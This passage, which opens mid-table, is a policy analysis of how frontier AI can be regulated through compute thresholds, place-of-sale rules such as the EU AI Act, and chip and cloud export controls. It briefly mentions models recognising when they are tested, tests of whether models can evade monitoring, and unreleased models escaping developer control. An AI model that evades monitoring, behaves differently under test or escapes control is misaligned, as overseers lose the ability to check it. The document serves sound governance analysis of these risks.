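| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

The last column matters most for a law about the frontier. Two years after a legislature sets the threshold, a developer can stay just under it and still build a model that would have taken 36 times as much compute when the threshold was set. Counting from the start of California's law, New York's threshold will be a year out of date when it takes effect.

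The 10²⁶-operation threshold no longer reliably covers the best model, and it may cover an inefficient model while missing a better one. Legislators could reasonably have expected the best models to stay above the threshold, because developers had usually put their efficiency gains into bigger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI broke this pattern. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for its initial training alone. But after the very large GPT-4.5 disappointed in early 2025, GPT-5 was smaller than the trend implied. Epoch AI's rough estimates put GPT-5 below 10²⁶ and xAI's Grok 4 above it, so the threshold still covers some models.

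### Lower thresholds, capability tests and company size

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature must vote on any change. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible, and every alternative to the present threshold fails at least one.

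Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, and developers could still predict roughly where each planned model will fall. The EU AI Act already uses a figure of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties. But if California divided its threshold by six every year, it would soon cover developers of much weaker models. The first cut, to 1.7 × 10²⁵, would cover the original GPT-4 from 2023. The second, to 2.8 × 10²⁴, would put the threshold just above Gemma 3 27B, which runs on a good graphics card. The revenue threshold would spare small developers most of the burden. Choosing the rate of decline is harder, because the two estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than 11 after three years. A legislature would do better to review the number each year than to write a formula into the law.

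Capability tests measure something closer to what worries legislators. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan favors combining capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. A threshold based on such tests wouldn't weaken as training became more efficient. But nobody knows a model's score until after training, so regulators can't use it to decide who needs permission to start a large run. Newer models are also better at recognizing when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

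OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which is available earlier. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects gains in efficiency at that stage. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a better guide than compute alone.

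But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement. According to figures in IT之家, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower capability score (137 against 149), so a rule setting a minimum loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on the test data and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so it is hard to compare across companies.

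The remaining option is to regulate companies by their size or spending. Revenue is easy to check, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts to train a model. Under SB 53 as written, however, revenue alone doesn't bring a company under the revenue-based rules, because it must also pass the compute threshold. If the legislature made either test sufficient, the law would cover Anthropic even if its models became efficient enough to fall below that threshold. It would also cover a supermarket chain that trains a small general-purpose model for customer service, but not a rich laboratory without customers whose models stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

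A threshold based on AI research spending avoids both mistakes. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, which would put it far above a threshold of, say, $1 billion a year. Research spending would include the experiments that use most of a developer's compute but don't count toward any single model. It would also be the same whether the company trained in Texas, Abu Dhabi or both.

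A spending threshold also has problems. A company like Google would have to separate its AI research from everything else it does with its chips, and a foreign developer might not disclose its accounts. The act New York's governor signed in 2025 used thresholds based on the cost of compute, but an amendment replaced them with California's revenue threshold, according to the National Law Review. This made the two states' laws easier to comply with together, but it also left both dependent on the same threshold for computing operations.

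The best replacement is probably a spending threshold to decide which companies the law covers, with capability tests to decide which of their models need the strictest precautions. This would keep Anthropic under Californian law for as long as the company stayed in California, but it would not cover a small company that reaches a dangerous level of capability on a modest budget a year or two after the leading companies. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

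## Rules tied to the place of sale

A government with no frontier developers of its own can still regulate frontier AI if people in its territory want to buy it. Under a rule tied to the place of sale, anyone who offers a model to users in the jurisdiction has to comply, wherever they built it.

A developer can't escape this kind of rule by moving. If OpenAI left San Francisco for Abu Dhabi and kept its European customers, it would have the same obligations to the European Union as before. In the stay-or-leave model, C′ equals C, so the rule gives no reason to relocate. Displacement also matters less, because a Chinese developer that overtook OpenAI would have to meet the same conditions to sell in Europe. The rule depends on the size of the market and hardly at all on where developers are, so it could still work even if the second premise failed completely.

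Diffusion is a bigger problem because it gives regulators more sellers to watch, and because a developer that gives its model away may have no sales to lose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The leading example is the EU AI Act of 2024. Under *Article 2*, it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change this scope. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The Act's preamble says this includes selling access over the internet and letting people download the weights.

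Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate the risks a release could pose, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains. Providers must also test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

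The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it probably still covers many of the Claude models that fall below California's. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the EU's threshold will stay useful for about 15 months longer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the market. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so its largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

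Some companies could avoid the duties through the Act's definitions. ESM3, a protein model, might help someone design a biological weapon. But *The Case for ESM3* argues that the current rules don't seem to let regulators classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so its developer would have no duty under the Act to restrict access. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company could put a person between an AI system and a decision used in the EU, then argue that the output came from the person. A developer could also process copyrighted works outside the EU, where it is unclear how far EU copyright law applies.

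In other ways, the Act has influence beyond what its text requires. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that an African company the Act doesn't clearly cover may still have to meet its requirements because a European customer insists on them.

### Bradford's five conditions

A company that has to change its product for one market may decide to sell the changed version everywhere. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict car emission standards. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later applied the idea to the EU and called it the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies voluntarily follow the rule in other markets, and de jure when other governments copy the rule. In 1994, for example, twelve eastern states asked the federal government to let them adopt California's new car standards.

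Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes the five conditions that Bradford gives for a rule to spread:

- Market size: leaving a large market costs a company more, so a large market can impose stricter rules.
- Regulatory capacity: the regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations.
- Strict standards: the jurisdiction wants stricter rules than others have, since otherwise there is nothing to spread.
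- Inelastic targets: companies can't avoid the rule by moving the thing it regulates, as shipowners do when they register their ships in Liberia.
- Non-divisibility: making different versions for different markets costs more than making one version that meets the strictest rule.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a modified version of these conditions to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread beyond the EU, especially the rules for "high-risk" products such as medical devices. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. The draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might affect them anyway, because developers would want the products that customers built on their models to meet EU requirements by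 default.

The EU, with about 450 million people, easily meets the condition of market size. Losing any large market is expensive for a frontier developer because most of its costs come before the first sale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers, leaving 85 cents for everything else. At the third-quarter rate, giving up a market that supplied a tenth of its revenue would cost it about $5.8 billion a year. Europe has less leverage during a chip shortage, because a developer could offset some of the loss by using the freed capacity for customers elsewhere.

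Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to have both the capacity and the strict standards. For frontier AI, strictness now looks like the weaker of these two conditions, because American states have passed similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that measures such as safety frameworks and risk assessments recur in American state bills and international rules. A developer that already complies with SB 53 would have to change less to comply with the EU AI Act. This makes the developer more likely to stay in the European market, but it also means that the EU's rules add less to what the developer already does.

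Frontier AI also meets the condition of inelastic targets, because a bank in Frankfurt is unlikely to move to Texas to get a better AI model. Siegmann and Anderljung interpret this condition partly in terms of demand. If compliance made a model worse or more expensive and Europeans then bought much less of it, developers would have less reason to stay in the European market.

Non-divisibility varies most from rule to rule. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes by how early in development the European version has to split off, or fork, from the other. A rule about what a chatbot may tell its users allows a late fork, since the developer can add a filter for European accounts at almost no cost. A rule about training data forces an early fork, so a second version would need its own training run. Even with a late fork, the company has to know which users should get which version, which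 Anthropic couldn't determine in time when the June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5.

### When a rule spreads and when a company leaves

The conditions fit into a simple comparison. Suppose that a company earns a yearly profit of P in the regulated market and would pay K a year to meet its rule there. Maintaining a second version costs D, and selling the compliant version everywhere loses L in other markets, where customers may prefer the original. The company then has three options:

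- Leaving the market costs P.
- Selling two versions costs K + D.
- Selling the compliant version everywhere costs K + L.

The rule spreads when the last option is the cheapest, which requires L to be smaller than D and K + L to be smaller than P. The figures in the table are invented.

| Invented case (billions of dollars a year) | P | K | D | L | Leave | Two versions | One version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
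| Large market, rule on training | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | The rule spreads |
| Large market, rule on outputs | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.5 | The company complies only there |
| Small market, rule on training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | The company leaves |

Rules on training have the best chance of changing a model for everyone, but they are also the most likely to make a company abandon a small market.

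### Josephson's estimates for California

Josephson estimates about an 80% chance that a Californian rule would spread de facto if it covered models trained on Californians' personal data, and the same chance if it sorted AI products by risk, as the EU's draft did. The estimate is about 20% for a rule that required safety features in any model above a compute threshold. These are personal judgments and were not calculated, but the reasoning is clear enough to check.

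A developer that trains on text from across the internet can't tell which parts Californians wrote, so it can't leave them out. Moving the training run to London wouldn't help, because it would use the same data. Data is also used from the start of training, so making a second version is expensive. And California's voters had shown that they wanted strict privacy rules when 56.2% of them approved a stronger privacy law in 2020. The 80% for risk-based rules comes mostly from Siegmann and Anderljung's arguments about the EU.

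Under a compute threshold, a developer could fork the model later in training by saving a copy before training passes the threshold and selling that copy in California. Josephson also saw little public will to regulate large models.

The 20% now seems too low. California has since passed SB 53, so public will was less of an obstacle than Josephson expected. A half-trained copy would also be a worse product. If each doubling of compute brings about three months of progress, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, businesses in Los Angeles would be using a model about three months behind the one in Houston. A developer might accept that if the required safety features made the full model much less useful. It would have little reason to do so for a rule like SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish documents that people anywhere can read.

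The 80% figure for personal data seems too high for companies that train on their own users' posts. In June 2024, after the Irish data protection regulator objected, Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts but kept using Americans' posts. Meta knows roughly where its account holders live, while a developer that copies text from the open web usually doesn't know where the people who wrote it live.

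### Products that companies held back from Europe

Several companies have delayed AI products in Europe or left them out of the market.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Italy only) | November 2022 | Unavailable for about four weeks in April 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
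| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | License excludes people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

None of these cases tested the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which came into force only in August 2025. But they show that companies want European customers enough to change their products. To return to Italy, OpenAI added age checks and a form that lets Europeans object to the use of their data. Around the same time, it gave users everywhere the option to turn off their chat history, which may have been a small Brussels effect.

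But none of the companies stopped selling elsewhere in the meantime. Google kept improving Bard with users in other countries while it answered the Irish regulator's questions. The rules delayed Europeans' access to these products and probably did little to slow the technology. That is good enough for a rule on privacy in Europe, but a rule meant to stop a dangerous model from existing would have failed.

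Llama is the clearest example of the limits of this leverage, because Meta gives the weights away and so had little European revenue to lose. Its license still lets Europeans use products that other companies build on the models, and anyone willing to ignore the license can find a copy online. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market takes over the provider's duties. Regulators can then hold that company responsible, but a small software company can't redo safety tests that Meta was much better equipped to run.

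Chinese developers of open-weight models pose the same problem. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue is hard to collect from a company with no office or bank account in the EU, and the weights remain available after the Commission orders their withdrawal.

### Models that nobody sells

A rule tied to the place of sale may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In that time, thieves could steal a model, it could escape its developer's control, or the developer could use it to build a more capable model that nobody fully understands.

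*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that it is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. If an engineer in Dublin works with an unreleased American model, the Act might apply because a company is using the system inside the EU. If the model writes a software update in California for customers in France, the Act might apply because they use its output there. However, the Act exempts systems and models that exist only for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market.

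The arguments for coverage are stronger for AI systems, meaning complete products such as a chatbot, than for the models inside them. The scope article brings systems under the Act in several ways, but it mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. The duties on systemic risk, however, apply to models. The preamble exempts a model that its provider uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which favors covering unreleased frontier models. A developer could answer that the preamble isn't binding and that the scope article covers a model only once its provider places it on the market.

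The gap is narrower for a model that its developer later sells in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, requires reports on the risks of internal use, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. But a developer could keep its strongest model for itself and sell Europeans a weaker one.

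The EU could close more of the gap by requiring any company that sells a model in Europe to assess all the models it trains, including those it never sells. This would work only as long as developers needed European customers. A company that earned enough by using its best models in its own businesses could leave the European market and avoid the duty.

### Assessment before training or internal use

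The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require government testing before a developer could put a model on the market. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, also concentrates on deployment and says the government should be able to block it when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

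In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation should apply earlier in a model's development. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block either step, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer also couldn't use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend that period. The agency would also set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no numbers.

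*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published a similar proposal a few hours later. They wrote that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Both companies have also voluntarily delayed their next models. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

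A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress six weeks earlier was much weaker. The bill would have let the Commerce Department stop a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale described in SB 53. It would also have barred every other federal agency from halting a model's development or internal use, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws.

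Early assessment is also hard to do well because, before training, it has to rely on forecasts and the developer's security plans. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* warns that a company could easily game a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate one as its own policy. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short.

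A law like the one Amodei proposes would close the gap for internal models by regulating development. It would therefore depend again on where developers are and whether they stay. It would suit the United States, which has most of the developers, but the EU has few frontier developers and has to rely on its market.

### Markets that are too small

A country with a small market and few developers has the least influence. Britain's economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that if Britain demanded something companies weren't already doing, they might leave the British market instead of complying, and that strict rules could deny people there the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk to the world. Google DeepMind's London laboratories give the government another way to regulate one leading developer,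 but not the others.

Losing access to a model wouldn't protect Britain from its misuse either. A criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital, while the hospital's security staff couldn't use it to find the weak points first.

The argument is weaker for rules that cost little to follow. Italy's market is smaller than Britain's, yet OpenAI made changes to return to it, partly because other European regulators could have made the same demands. Ritchie and colleagues recommend that Britain build on companies' existing commitments and the EU's requirements. A developer that already complied with the EU's rules would then pay almost nothing extra to comply with Britain's, so it would have little reason to leave. Britain could set a high standard this way, but only if a larger market had already imposed it.

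## Rules tied to chips and cloud computing

A country whose small market gives it little influence over AI developers may still supply something they all need. The Netherlands has a smaller economy than Britain, yet a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A rule tied to chips applies to the controlled input wherever it goes, so it can affect a developer with no office, staff or customers in the country that made the rule.

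### How a country claims authority over foreign-made chips

An AI chip passes through several countries before anyone trains a model on it, and most stages have some link to the United States.

| Stage | Leading companies | Main location | Link to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits | ASML | Netherlands | American parts, including a light source made in San Diego |
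| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | American machines and software in the factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | American machines and software in the factories |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | California | Engineers design the chips there |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Data centers in many countries | The companies have their headquarters there |

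American export law covers foreign-made goods in two main ways. Under the first, a foreign product usually falls under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The second, the foreign direct product rule, can cover goods that contain nothing American. It applies if the manufacturer used listed American technology or software, or made the goods in a plant whose essential equipment was produced with such technology. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied a version of this rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In December 2024 the department added two more versions, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

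The same reasoning can extend from chips to models. Under the January 2025 rule on model weights, described in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a closed model trained abroad with 10²⁶ or more operations could count as the direct product of controlled American chips. If OpenAI had trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, the weights would have stayed under American export law. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, but a future government could bring it back.

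These claims work mainly because foreign companies can't do without American suppliers. Washington also needs other governments to cooperate, since the Dutch government decides what ASML may export. As Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, ASML doesn't ship its most advanced machines to China, but it still expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from there.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

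*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because large numbers of chips need big buildings and a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical limit. And its supply chain is concentrated, so a government has to deal with only a few companies.

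Detection has worked well for individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, at a cost of $6.4 billion. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, then calculated how much heat they could remove and therefore how much power the chips could draw. It compared the result with the capacity of the substation and backup generators. But satellite images can't show who is using the chips. Restrictions on who can get chips have also proved weaker than they looked, because a company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one.

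The supply chain remains concentrated regardless of who the leading developers are. If Moonshot overtook OpenAI, or a new French company overtook both, the best chips would almost certainly still come from TSMC. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as equal in AI models to the G7 countries and their partners, but rates the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure.

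The concentration in chips may also last longer than the concentration of developers. More efficient training lets a small company match last year's best model with fewer chips, but it doesn't make chips easier to manufacture. ASML spent nearly two decades and more than €6 billion developing its most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030. A war over Taiwan could end the concentration much sooner by destroying the chip factories there.

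### What a cloud provider can do

Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so a cloud provider can enforce a rule long after the chips have left the factory. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs that providers could do for regulators: protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off those that break the rules. A provider can cut off a customer within hours, but a government can hardly recover a chip after allowing its export.

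It is harder to verify who is using rented chips and for what. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it usually doesn't look at what the customer runs on them. A customer can also rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. In April 2026, ChinaTalk argued that the US government needed a scheme for checking cloud customers' identities, to enforce its existing controls and to learn how Chinese companies were getting around them.

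### From buying chips to renting them

American chip controls are the best available test of how a rule tied to chips holds up once companies try to avoid it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A year later, it extended the restrictions to weaker chips and more countries because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The bureau also began to require a license for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains.

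These rules didn't clearly stop Chinese companies from using chips that somebody else owned. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing power to China. In May 2025 the bureau warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, but it didn't ban all such training.

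The bureau supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority over renting. The bill hasn't become law. In mid-November 2026 the bureau issued its own rule anyway, and it took effect on November 19. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out how it works:

- An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.
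- Data centers that share work count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run among linked sites.
- If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.
- Operators that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license.

The rule can also cover chips already in a data center. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later begins to provide restricted access needs permission for the change of use.

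The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. A data center therefore passes the limit with 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

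The limit is strict enough for today's frontier models. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 38 times as many H100s as the rule allows without a license. With 757 H100s, a company could train a model like Gemma 3 27B in about three months. But the limit will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a cluster just below the limit could match today's 10²⁶-operation run in about two years, or in nearly four at the slower rate. The bureau could lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more data centers.

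The rule has other gaps:

- It covers only foreign data centers, because nobody has exported a chip that is still in Texas. A Chinese developer could in principle rent chips there, although American officials would find that easier to notice and stop.
- Chips used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the one that suggests products in an online store, don't need a license if the exporter reports the arrangement. A data center would have to make sure that its customer didn't use them for anything else.
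- Whether a customer may use the chips still depends on where it or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that moved to Singapore, as Manus did, might no longer fall under the rule. The bureau expects data centers to check for indirect Chinese ownership and control, but a company with foreign investors and founders living abroad might pass.

A court could also strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly lets the bureau regulate a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already owns. The bureau's support for a new law makes its claim to that authority look weaker. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already applied when a Chinese company was the main user of a data center, which will surprise operators who relied on its earlier advice.

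### The effect on Moonshot

The November rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Nvidia quickly responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot also reportedly responded by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center.

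Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The same source said that computing power available in China couldn't make up for the loss.

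These forecasts come from an unnamed insider and describe the worst case. The bureau will review license requests one by one, and existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). American developers' defenses against distillation are also slowing Moonshot, so it will be hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the chip rule. Moonshot is now looking for computing power in Europe. The rule still applies there, because it covers controlled chips in every foreign country, but a European operator might get a license.

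The American government took four years to restrict chip renting, and Moonshot released three major models in the last year and a half of that period. Such a delay is a serious weakness in a field that changes within months. Still, a leading Chinese developer expects to fall behind schedule without chips it isn't allowed to buy, so the American controls retain much of their effect.

### How much Huawei can produce

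Chip controls will keep that effect until Chinese developers can get enough good chips at home, most likely from Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's chips.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the company's chips this year will use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for some work.

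| Estimates by Epoch AI (H100-equivalents a year) | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |
| 2030, optimistic case for Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | no estimate |

By 2028, Huawei should be limited less by memory and more by the quality of its chips. Without ASML's best machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can't fit transistors nearly as close together as TSMC can. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip to use this technique won't arrive until 2030. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind Nvidia until then.

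Even the optimistic case for 2030 is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. But 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents is more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026, and developers are building today's frontier models with only part of that 2026 output. A Chinese developer could be far behind the American leaders in 2030 and still have plenty of computing power to build a model that worries regulators.

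China may already have enough domestic chips for one very large training run. The Horinger site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if its chips worked as efficiently as a typical Nvidia cluster, though they probably wouldn't. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs. Electricity is a smaller obstacle, since China has more than enough for the chips it has.

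### Bills to stop AI work from moving abroad

Existing chip controls are meant to hold back China. Two American bills would use the same power to stop AI work from moving abroad when rules at home become stricter.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect communities and the climate from the effects of data centers.

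By itself, a moratorium would encourage companies to build elsewhere. Section 4 therefore orders the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban also covers shipments between foreign countries. In the stay-or-leave model, this raises A, the advantage of staying, because it makes every alternative worse. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape the moratorium would have trouble getting new chips there.

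The clause is much too broad as written. The export ban would begin the day the bill became law. Even the United States would not yet have the laws the bill describes, and probably no other country would either. To qualify, a country might need rules on union jobs in data centers as well as on AI safety. The bill has no exception for allies and doesn't define how closely a foreign law must match its requirements. Nvidia could then not sell its chips for new data centers in the United States, Britain or Japan. Samsung, TSMC and ASML would have a far stronger reason to remove American technology from their products than they have today, when most of the world market is still open to them.

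The bill also doesn't mention renting compute in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is outside both the United States and China. An American developer could get around the bill by moving its next training run to one of those existing data centers, at least until they were full or out of date.

The bill also wouldn't stop Huawei from making chips. If the United States keeps 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it will have about 17 million H100-equivalents from that source alone. Huawei would need about 17 years to make that many at its expected 2028 rate, but only about one year at the optimistic rate for 2030. A moratorium of a year or two would therefore carry little risk of China catching up in hardware, as long as Chinese developers couldn't get many foreign chips, but the risk would be much greater if the moratorium continued into the 2030s.

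The second bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is less specific about chips. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would ban developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and people who tried could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States can't imprison a developer in Beijing, so the summary proposes international agreements, coordination with allies, and "policies such as export controls" for the rest of the world.

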